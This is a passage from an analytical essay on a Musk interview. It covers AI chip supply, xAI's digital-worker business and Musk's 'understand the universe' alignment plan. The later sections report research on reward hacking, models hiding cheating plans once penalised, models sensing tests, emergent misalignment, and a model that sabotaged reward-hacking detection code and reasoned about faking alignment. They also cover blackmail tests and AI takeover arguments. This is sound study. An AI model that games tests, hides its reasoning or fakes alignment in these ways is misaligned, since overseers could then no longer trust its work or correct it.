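Memory takes more than five times as many wafers as the processors. Musk called memory his "biggest concern", and these figures support him. The world's factories start roughly two million wafers a month of DRAM, the kind of memory AI chips use, and memory for 100 GW would take about half of them. For comparison, all of TSMC's factories, including those for old and simple chips, make about 1.4 million wafers a month. At 300 GW, the total for memory and processors would be around three to four million wafers a month, and Patel's "millions" would be correct.

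Musk has asked TSMC, Samsung and the memory maker Micron to build faster, and guaranteed to buy what they make. He said they were already expanding as fast as they could, but he also agreed with Collison that suppliers are cautious. He thought this was reasonable for people who have lived through ten booms and crashes in the memory business.

### ASML and the TeraFab

Collison asked whether Musk was worried that China, despite its skill in manufacturing, had not managed to copy TSMC. Musk answered that what China had failed to copy was ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has about a fourteenth of the wavelength of the light used in older machines. Chinese firms can print fine patterns with the older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. Musk also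 told Collison, correctly, that China had never been able to buy the newer machines, which export controls have kept out of the country since 2019.

Intel and Samsung buy the same equipment from ASML and have both struggled to match TSMC, so the machines can't be the whole explanation. Patel asked whether Musk thought he could do without the process knowledge of thousands of Taiwanese specialists. Musk replied that most engineers don't have PhDs, which is true but doesn't explain how TeraFab would acquire that knowledge.

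Musk said "I don't know how to build a fab yet" and added that the project could "just flounder in failure". He planned to build a small factory, make his mistakes there, and then build a large one. He would start with standard equipment and redesign it to run faster. He compared this to the Boring Company, his tunnelling business, which began with a machine it had bought.

The schedule looks impossible by the industry's standards. Musk said a new factory takes five years to reach high-volume production with few defective chips. Five years from the interview is February 2031, but he wants chips for 100 GW by 2030, and the small factory has to come first. TeraFab is now a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla, but SpaceX still says it "plans" to make chips there and lists chips among the constraints it has yet to solve. Until TeraFab produces chips, SpaceX will compete for the same scarce supply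 as everyone building data centers on the ground.

### Launching from the Moon

To go beyond about a terawatt a year, Musk wants to launch satellites from the Moon with a mass driver, an electric track that would fling them into space without a rocket. Factories there would make solar cells from lunar silicon and radiators from lunar aluminium. The chips would come from Earth, at least at first, because they are light. He thinks this could reach a petawatt (1,000 terawatts) a year.

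The physics is sound. Musk's launch speed of 2.5 kilometres a second is just above the Moon's escape velocity, and lunar soil is about a fifth silicon, as he said. Accelerating a ton to that speed takes 3.1 billion joules. A satellite that produces 100 kilowatts per ton generates that much energy in less than nine hours.

The main obstacle to launching a petawatt a year from the Moon is industrial capacity. At 100 kilowatts per ton, the satellites would weigh 10 billion tons, about five times the world's annual steel output, and the mass driver would have to launch more than 300 tons every second. Launching from the Moon wouldn't relieve the chip shortage either. At a kilowatt per chip, a petawatt a year needs a trillion chips a year, 10,000 times the 100 million that Musk doesn't yet know how to make.

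Musk justified going to the Moon by the goal of harnessing a millionth of the Sun's power, but he underestimated that power by a factor of a thousand. Adding a petawatt a year would take 380,000 years to reach that goal, even if no satellite ever wore out, compared with about 350 years on his figure.

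## xAI's plan to sell digital workers

Patel told Musk that OpenAI was making $20 billion a year in revenue, Anthropic $10 billion and xAI reportedly $1 billion, and asked how xAI would catch up. Musk replied that a company with a digital human emulator would have access to "trillions of dollars of revenue". Collison compared the emulator to a very talented remote worker. xAI calls the project MacroHard, a joke about Microsoft. Musk thinks emulating a human digitally is the most useful thing AI can do until it has robots.

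### A self-driving computer

Musk said xAI would take "pretty much the Tesla path". Tesla trains its driving software on huge amounts of video from cars with human drivers, to teach it to turn camera images into steering and braking. An emulator would turn what is on a computer screen into keystrokes and mouse movements. When Collison asked whether this meant training on vast quantities of human behaviour, Musk jokingly declined to say.

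Musk revealed part of the plan five weeks after the interview. GDN Online's *Musk unveils Tesla xAI joint project* describes a system in which Grok acts as a high-level "navigator" while a Tesla-built AI agent handles the live screen video and the keyboard and mouse. Musk calls the system Digital Optimus. According to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Unveils Digital Optimus* (2026), it automates office work by imitating what people do on screen.

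Musk's emulator would appeal to clients because they wouldn't have to change their software. A company that automates customer service usually has to connect the AI to old systems, many of which have no interface for other programs. The emulator would instead use the same apps as the outsourced staff it replaced. xAI would then move on to harder work, such as chip design, where the emulator could run 1,000 or 10,000 copies of the standard engineering programs at once. Musk expects it eventually to determine what a chip should look like without using those programs.

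Tesla's experience with self-driving only partly supports xAI's plan. Office software is an easier place to learn than a road, because an agent can practise on thousands of machines at once and undo most of its mistakes. But Tesla had millions of cars collecting examples of driving, and xAI had no comparable supply of recordings of people at work. Self-driving also took Tesla many years longer than Musk predicted, and Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Tesla has solved it even now.

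### What happens to a trillion dollars when the price falls

Musk put customer service at about 1% of the world economy, or "close to a trillion dollars all in". That looks high for call centres alone. Gartner estimated in 2022 that the world had about 17 million contact-centre agents, so each would have to cost $59,000 a year to reach a trillion dollars. The typical American customer service worker earns about $43,000, and many agents work in countries where pay is far lower. Musk may have been including software, phone systems and shop or office staff who help customers as part of another job. The outsourced part of the market, where he wants to start, is worth around $100 billion.

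The trillion-dollar figure, even if it is right, is what companies pay for human work. Musk plans to charge "a fraction of the cost", so all AI suppliers together would earn less than that. The table shows how much revenue they would share.

| AI price compared with human work | Same amount of work | Twice as much | Five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
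| A tenth | $100 billion | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| A fiftieth | $20 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

A fiftieth of the current price is conceivable. If one Nvidia B200, at October's rental price of about $6 an hour, could handle 20 customers at once, the computing would cost 30 cents per customer per hour, compared with about $20 in wages for an American agent. Companies would probably buy more customer service if it were that cheap, such as by answering every call immediately in any language. But people contact customer service because something has gone wrong, so they seem unlikely to want fifty times as much of it.

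Musk said there are "no barriers to entry" in customer service, meaning that xAI could get in easily. But any other company with an emulator could too, and he expects all his rivals to build one. If they do, competition would push down the price, and most of the savings would go to the clients and their customers. AI suppliers would keep large profits only if they had something the others lacked, such as a better model or more computing capacity.

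Musk's other argument has the same weakness. He pointed out that the most valuable companies produce digital output: Nvidia sends files to Taiwan, Apple sends files to China, and other companies make the physical products. He concluded that an emulator could create one of the world's most valuable companies "overnight". But he also said that Nvidia's files are worth so much because no other company can make files that good. An emulator that matched Nvidia's engineers would be very useful, but if five companies sold one, chip designs would no longer be scarce.

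Musk's argument works better for tasks that nobody can do yet. Collison distinguished work that many people can do from work at the limit of human ability, such as designing a turbine that burns 10% less fuel or finding a new drug. A new drug keeps its value even when labour is cheap, because a patent keeps competitors out. Musk agreed that xAI would have to start with easy tasks and move on to harder ones, so the trillions of dollars he predicted depend mostly on how hard a task it can eventually do.

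### A secret path and faster hardware

Patel kept returning to the competition, asking why xAI would win when every AI company is trying new data and new algorithms. Musk joked that xAI would try data and then algorithms, and that if those failed he wasn't sure what would work. More seriously, he said he was "pretty sure" he knew the path.

He gave a better answer near the end of the interview. He said that people carry ideas between AI companies when they change jobs, so one company is rarely more than about six months ahead. He also said that all the companies will eventually run short of hardware, and that the one that can add it fastest will lead. He expected that to be xAI.

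If Musk is right about how quickly ideas spread, his secret path would give xAI a lead of only about six months. His case therefore depends on hardware, where he had good evidence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that xAI's computing capacity reached 1.4 GW in the second quarter, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. That 3.5-fold increase was slightly faster than OpenAI's growth in 2025. But although xAI has the largest single site, OpenAI had already reached a larger total capacity, about 1.9 GW, by the end of 2025.

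Mowshowitz thinks the whole discussion misses the point because it doesn't explain why xAI would be the company to succeed, or why anyone would care about the revenue if it did. He argues that AI that could do anything a person can do at a computer could also do AI research and operate robots by remote control, so it wouldn't have to wait for Optimus. He expects such AI to transform the world and probably kill everyone, so he asks what use SpaceX stock would be.

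His objection is convincing if the emulator meets Musk's own definition. A machine that can replace any programmer, scientist or executive would change the whole economy, so xAI could not simply collect a share of the economy as it is now. Musk partly agrees. He told Collison that helping human companies become more productive is "simply a short-term thing" and that companies run entirely by AI and robots will soon outperform them. The business plan makes more sense for a weaker product that can handle customer service and routine office work but still needs people for the rest, though that product would be worth much less than Musk claimed.

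### Whether 2026 was soon enough

Musk's end-of-2026 deadline for digital human emulation didn't require xAI to be the company that solved it, so any company's system counts.

AI has become very good at operating a computer. The best-known test, OSWorld, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser's settings. Human testers completed about 72% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March, on a revised version of the test. Most of these tasks take a person only minutes, though, and the testers were students who hadn't used some of the programs before. A high score shows that a model can find its way around a screen, but Musk's emulator would need to do much more than that.

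METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported on 20 November that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that can be checked. An employer would want a higher success rate. In METR's 2025 tests, GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but four times out of five only on tasks of about 25 minutes. If the same ratio holds for today's best models, they would succeed four times out of five on tasks of about five hours.

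The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing Musk's claim. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built it from 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including architecture, video and game design, and asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved so much since then that this score is a poor guide to what they can do now. Results for models released by the end of December 2026 would be a better test of Musk's prediction. Even a score of 50%, which would be a very large improvement, would fall short of his claim that AI could do "anything".

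xAI itself released Grok Bot on 11 August. 新浪网's *Grok Bot数字同事上线* (2026) describes it as a team of "digital colleagues" that have their own computers in the cloud and work around the clock. Knudsen (2026), in *SpaceX AIs nye KI-agenter kommer med egen «datamaskin» og jobber hele tiden*, reports the same features. At launch it was an early test version for xAI's highest-paying subscribers. That is a real product of the kind Musk described, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

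On Musk's strict definition, the prediction has almost certainly failed, with less than four weeks left in 2026. Some of the best evidence is that xAI still employs hundreds of engineers whose work can largely be done at a computer. If he had meant only customer service and other routine tasks, the prediction would look roughly right. Even the strict version was less foolish than most of his deadlines. At the rate of progress METR reports, the tasks that models can handle become about ten times longer in a year, so his prediction could be only a year or two early.

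### Selling computing power to rivals

xAI now mostly sells computing capacity. SpaceX's accounts group xAI with the social network X in a segment called "Super Intelligence". *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) traces the name to President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence".

In 2025 the segment had $3.2 billion in revenue, including X's advertising and subscriptions. Tunguz, an investor who analysed SpaceX's filing for its share offering, gives the segment's operating margin as −199%, an operating loss of about $6.4 billion. The segment also spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX nevertheless put its total potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of it to AI. The AI share, $26.5 trillion, is on the scale of Musk's trillions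 and equals more than a fifth of the world economy.

Most of the segment's second-quarter revenue, $1.6 billion of $2.56 billion, came from new computing contracts rather than digital workers. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use the first Colossus data centre, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. A single buyer accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* concludes that it was probably Anthropic. That share comes to about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the new computing revenue, though ICT Business also lists Google and the startup Reflection AI as customers.

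The segment still lost $1.26 billion that quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment's revenue then nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, including $2.37 billion from Starlink and related services, so the other two segments together made about $0.4 billion. If the rocket business lost roughly as much as in the previous quarter, the AI segment made nearly $1 billion. SpaceX also spent $19.6 billion on buildings and equipment in those three months, more than its total revenue, so its profit was far too small to pay for the expansion.

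The contracts have grown since. Anthropic reportedly expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, which should be in December. Google is paying $920 million a month for around 110,000 Nvidia chips. Together they would pay $48 billion a year, 15 times the segment's revenue in 2025. Google's price works out to about $11.50 per chip per hour, nearly twice the October price of renting a B200, although Google's chips may be newer. If they are GB300s, they need about 300 megawatts by xAI's estimate. That much capacity would cost about $2.6 billion a year at Epoch AI's figure for a typical data centre, and Google is paying $11 billion.

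Anthropic's contracts could be worth $120.5 billion by 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could leave if computing became cheaper elsewhere, and SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok.

### Grok's position

Musk has been frank about why he has so much capacity to rent out. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that he told staff at Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) says SpaceX bought the company to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic. Cursor might also supply some of the data that MacroHard lacked, since its users work inside its software.

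That same month Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes the name, and the story comes from a New York Times report published on 23 November. According to 卜's summary, Musk had recently told employees that renting capacity to competitors would earn more than using all of it for SpaceX's own AI. He made some engineers justify their chip use every week and warned that anyone who wasted chips could be fired.

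On 10 November he said publicly that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, by about 10 February 2027. Even then, xAI might not lead, because Anthropic already sells a model stronger than Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2.

Musk was right in February that his companies could build data centres unusually fast and that this would be valuable, but his prediction that it would make xAI the leader has so far been wrong. He argues that the company with the most hardware will win, yet he is renting much of his own to the competitor he most wants to beat. He can defend this as a way to pay for the next data centres, and the cancellation terms let him change his mind in 2027. Meanwhile, xAI's customers are paying for the chips that digital workers run on, and Anthropic and Google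 will compete with xAI to sell those workers.

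## Whether "understand the universe" is a safe goal for an AI

Patel asked Musk what good a colony on Mars would do if a dangerous AI could travel there on the same ship. Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was his main worry. He cares that consciousness and intelligence survive, and he expects most intelligence to be artificial before long. He called himself "very pro-human" and said he wants people to be at least "along for the ride". He bases this hope on xAI's mission to understand the universe.

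In Patel's transcript, Musk spreads his argument over about 20 minutes. It has five steps:

1. Humans will not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.
2. The future therefore depends on what such an AI values, so its makers should try to give it the right values.
3. An AI that aims to understand the universe has to seek the truth. It also has to preserve and spread intelligence and consciousness, because understanding needs a mind.
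4. A curious AI would find humanity more interesting than rocks, or than a few more copies of the same robot.
5. It would therefore preserve humanity and want to see it grow.

He added a warning that making an AI say things it doesn't believe can make it "go insane and do terrible things".

The argument leaves out whether anyone can give an AI a goal of their choosing. Musk admitted that Grok might not adhere to its mission ("These things are only probabilities") but said that trying is better than not trying. He could therefore be wrong either because an AI with this goal would be unsafe or because xAI would aim for this goal and produce an AI with a different one.

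### Control, obedience and a ban

Musk thinks it would be foolish to expect people to control AI if there were a million times more silicon than biological intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but objects that Musk is building such AI anyway. He quotes Rob Bensinger, who rejects the idea that humanity's only chance is for an AI to find people worth keeping. Bensinger would rather call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. He doesn't expect a ban to happen by default, but he sees no better option and thinks citizens can make one more likely by lobbying their representatives.

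Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk as saying at xAI's launch that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

The idea has gained supporters since then. A 2025 statement called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, adds that any country that understood the threat would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it.

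Musk can reasonably doubt that governments will agree about the threat in time. But he runs one of the few companies able to build the most advanced models, so a ban would be more realistic if he supported it.

Alexander suggests that developers train AI to follow orders first and debate its ultimate goal later. Musk could then order an obedient AI to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he makes it curious from the start, he can't change his mind. Musk's point about control doesn't rule this out. People may be unable to force a far more intelligent machine to obey, but it might still obey if training had taught it to value obedience. A better objection is that obedient AI gives great power to whoever gives the orders. Alexander appreciates that Musk doesn't want to be a dictator, but points out that Musk is still choosing the AI's goal.

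### Whether curiosity would protect people

Patel pointed out that humans also try to understand the universe, but don't expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. That is a reason to think an AI would let humanity survive, but not that humanity would grow, as Musk expects. Chimpanzees are endangered, and their numbers are falling. American laboratories also harmed chimpanzees in the pursuit of knowledge, carrying out invasive experiments on them for decades. The National Institutes of Health stopped supporting such work only in 2015, after experts had found most of it unnecessary and many people had objected on moral grounds.

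Alexander makes the same point about fruit flies, which interest many scientists but seldom benefit from that interest. He adds that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats, observed the results, and returned to experiments that were less pleasant for the rats. A curious AI might lose interest in human flourishing once it understood it, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group.

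Patel also asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would give the AI only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and would destroy all the information about how humanity might develop.

The best part of Musk's case is the argument that an AI trying to understand the universe would have reason to preserve humanity. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Extinction is also irreversible, so an AI unsure what it could still learn from people has a reason to keep them. But leaving Earth alone is a tiny sacrifice only for an AI that has already spread through the solar system. An AI still confined to Earth would compete with people for nearly all the land and energy it could reach.

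Mowshowitz objects that Musk compares humanity only with dull alternatives, such as identical robots. An AI that maximised a goal would compare keeping humans with everything else it could do with the same resources, including making robots that differ from one another. If it did keep humans, it might alter them to be as interesting as possible, which they might not enjoy. Mowshowitz also points out that Musk has switched goals, since observing interesting things isn't the same as understanding the universe. An AI that wanted to know humanity's future could most easily make it predictable by stopping its development.

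Even in simple systems, it is hard to define curiosity well enough to reward it. Alexander imagines an AI that values complexity and ends up preferring random noise to people, though he calls the scenario exaggerated. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere saw a small version of this. They rewarded a software agent for being surprised:

reward = (what the agent saw − what it predicted)²

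As the agent learns what a new room in a maze looks like, the room surprises it less, so the agent moves on. The researchers then added a television that showed a random picture whenever the agent changed the channel. The agent could never learn to predict the pictures, and it explored the maze much more slowly. Researchers found ways to avoid this particular problem only after they had seen it.

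These objections assume an AI that pursues one goal to the exclusion of everything else, and today's models don't behave like that. They learn from human writing and pick up many human values, so a Grok that had other values besides curiosity might coexist with people. But those other values would then be protecting people, rather than its curiosity. Musk himself plans to give Grok a separate instruction about humanity ("that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness"), which it wouldn't need if curiosity were enough.

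Alexander also doubts that xAI could produce a curious AI on purpose. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training. An AI might send probes to Neptune because it loves discovery, or because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. An AI with the second goal might later find that an empty solar system is easier to know completely. Alexander says every AI company has this problem, but that near misses are unusually bad when the target is curiosity. If he is right, trying to build a curious AI isn't necessarily better than not trying, because a failed attempt could turn out badly.

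### Being right about physics and lying to people

When asked how he would keep Grok truth-seeking, Musk said it should start from axioms that are as close to true as possible and don't contradict each other, then draw conclusions that follow with the right probability. That is good advice for forming accurate beliefs, but it doesn't give Grok any values, because facts about the universe don't imply that humans ought to survive.

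Patel countered with physicists who made real discoveries while serving Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it, and cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was on death row for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944 over remarks of that kind, but it released him without trial after about two weeks, and he went on building V-2 missiles. Patel was also wrong to call Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi. Heisenberg worked on the German nuclear project but never joined the Nazi party. A better example would have been Pascual Jordan, who helped found quantum mechanics, then joined the party and its storm troopers in 1933.

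Musk's reply also describes a scientist who does excellent physics for masters he secretly rejects. That example should worry Musk, because an AI could similarly perform well in training while hiding what it wants. *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that the most common reason to value truth is that it helps with achieving other goals. An AI with almost any goals could seek the truth for that reason, and accurate beliefs about people would help it deceive them.

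Musk took his warning about lying from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he tells it, the computer HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith without telling them what it was, and concluded that it had to take them there dead. He thinks the author, Arthur C. Clarke, was warning people not to make AI lie. Clarke did later attribute HAL's breakdown to a conflict between reporting accurately and keeping a secret. But Mowshowitz thinks the plot shows an AI doing what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted. Mowshowitz's reading fits Musk's summary better, because a HAL willing to keep lying could have left the crew alive. The danger came from conflicting orders and the lack of a rule that ranked the astronauts' lives above both orders.

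Musk also treats "politically correct" answers as lies. Some may be, but a model can answer cautiously without saying anything it represents as false.

### What reality can verify

Patel then raised reward hacking, such as a coding model deleting a failing test and reporting success. People can still catch this, but he worried about a future AI that designs a SpaceX engine in a way no human can follow and is rewarded for lying about it. Musk answered, "Reality is the best verifier." He expects future reinforcement learning to test an AI's designs against the laws of physics, which nobody can fool. Patel replied that an AI could still fool people about what happened in the test.

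Both are right about different parts of the process. Someone has to choose what to measure, build the test, read the instruments and turn the result into a reward. Physics determines only what happens during the test. The table shows which problems a physical test would catch.

| Problem | Does a physical test catch it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The design doesn't work | Yes, if the test resembles normal use | A rocket engine explodes on the stand |
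| The design gets the right reading in the wrong way | Only if someone looks for the cause | A circuit meant to generate a signal picks one up from a nearby computer |
| The product behaves differently under test | Only if it can't recognise the test | Volkswagen's diesel cars |
| It fails rarely or late | Only after many tests | A strut in a Falcon 9 |
| The AI lies about its reasons or gives harmful advice | Usually not | An engine that works but has a hidden way to disable it |

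The circuit example is real. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using an automated search to design an oscillator on physical hardware. One resulting circuit produced the right output by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. It passed a physical test, not a simulated one, but would have been useless outside that laboratory.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the company's diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and clean up the exhaust only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers eventually helped expose the cheating by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving, but by then the company had sold millions of the cars worldwide.

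Finding rare faults takes many tests. A design that fails once in a hundred uses has a 90% chance of passing ten tests in a row. It takes about 300 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first 18 flights. On the 19th, in 2015, a strut broke at what SpaceX said was a fifth of its rated load.

Physical tests are also slow. Reinforcement learning can require millions of attempts, so developers would have to do most of the training in simulation, where an AI can exploit the simulator's mistakes. Musk's method would be an improvement for engines and robots, but it wouldn't help much with customer service, politics or AI safety research, where people mostly have to judge the results themselves.

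### A debugger for the AI's mind

When asked how xAI would solve reward hacking, Musk proposed a debugger that would let engineers trace an error or attempted deception inside the model, down to single neurons if necessary, and find the stage of training that caused it. He compared this to stepping through a C++ program to find the line with a typing mistake. He thinks debugging is harder with AI but solvable, and he credited Anthropic with good work on it.

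Three months later, Anthropic published a tool that does part of this. A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. They reward descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

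One case closely matches what Musk described. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user wasn't a native English speaker. That led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

Finding hidden motives is harder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated investigators without access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with the paper's tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

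The tool also picked up things the models hadn't written. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions suggested that it suspected a test, though it never mentioned this. On a standard set of programming problems the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's output suggested that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. But the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and nobody can check them directly against what a model believes. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation.

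Truth probes are a simpler tool for a company that wants a truthful AI, but they may become unreliable after reinforcement learning. A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which the average score of such probes on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, after reinforcement learning that had never targeted the probe.

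The probe may not have been measuring truth. Researchers often train probes on examples where the model's instructions call for the true answer, so a probe can't learn to distinguish "true" from "what I am supposed to answer". When the instructions call for a false answer, a probe that tracks the instructions mistakes that answer for the true one. In one comparison, two versions of a probe were both perfect on ordinary examples, but on the same deceptive examples one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. If xAI used a probe like this to check whether Grok believes what it says, it might only learn whether Grok says what it was told to say.

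Musk's general idea has become more popular during 2026. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into finding the causes of present-day misbehaviour and less into its old aim of fully understanding how models work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Both teams have moved away from the complete, line-by-line understanding that Musk's comparison with C++ implies.

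### Why training on the readings may spoil them

Mowshowitz suspects that Musk wants to train an AI on the readings of an interpretability tool, which Mowshowitz calls "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes his rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method used to see how the model produced it.

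If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a tool detects deceptive thinking, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up deception or by representing it in a form the tool doesn't detect. Both earn the same reward, but in the second case the developer can no longer rely on the tool to detect deception. OpenAI reported a similar result in March 2025. When its researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning included plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning the plans.

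Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the taboo against using model internals in training goes too far. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that such training might help safety a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to research it. A comment under the essay makes the usual objection that developers need interpretability tools as an independent test of a model, so they shouldn't use them to train it.

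Mowshowitz may be reading too much into Musk's answer. Musk talked about tracing a mistake to its origin, and Anthropic did that with the Russian answers without rewarding the model for having the right activations. But a company that repeatedly changed its training data until the debugger found nothing would still be selecting for models that the debugger can't read, though more slowly than if it rewarded the activations directly.

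### How far trained values spread

Musk is betting that an AI trained to be right about the world will turn out well in other ways. Nobody has tested that directly, but several experiments show that narrow training can change a model's wider character.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The original model almost never gave such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. It almost disappeared in a control experiment where the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security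 class.

This gives some support to Musk's warning about HAL. The code was the same in both experiments, but only the model that learned to harm users without telling them became broadly malicious. It also gives some support to Musk's 2023 worry that teaching an AI to be good might make it easy to flip into the opposite. Alexander replied that there was little evidence of this. There is more now, but his other reply, that a curious AI could flip too, still holds. None of this shows that training a model to be polite or politically cautious has the same effect as training it to sabotage people's code.

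Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its answers.

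Standard safety training made the model behave well in chats but not in many tasks where it acted on its own. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, reducing the wider misbehaviour by 75–90% even though the model still learned to cheat. Musk plans to train AI against reality, and an AI that learns to exploit a loophole in a physical test may also learn to misbehave in other ways.

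Good behaviour can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested mostly older Claude models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time at first, and the table shows the rate after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
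|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked with a 28th as much text, although the AI in them was only advising someone else. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should act, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about that statement and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65%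 to 19%.

Musk's mission statement could therefore affect Grok's behaviour, provided xAI trains Grok on it and explains the reasons behind it. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. They also found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name, which suggests that some of the good behaviour was tied to the character rather than the underlying model. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

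Other researchers have had more success with specific faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to counter ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already have public tests, and there is no such test for whether a superintelligent AI would want to keep people around.

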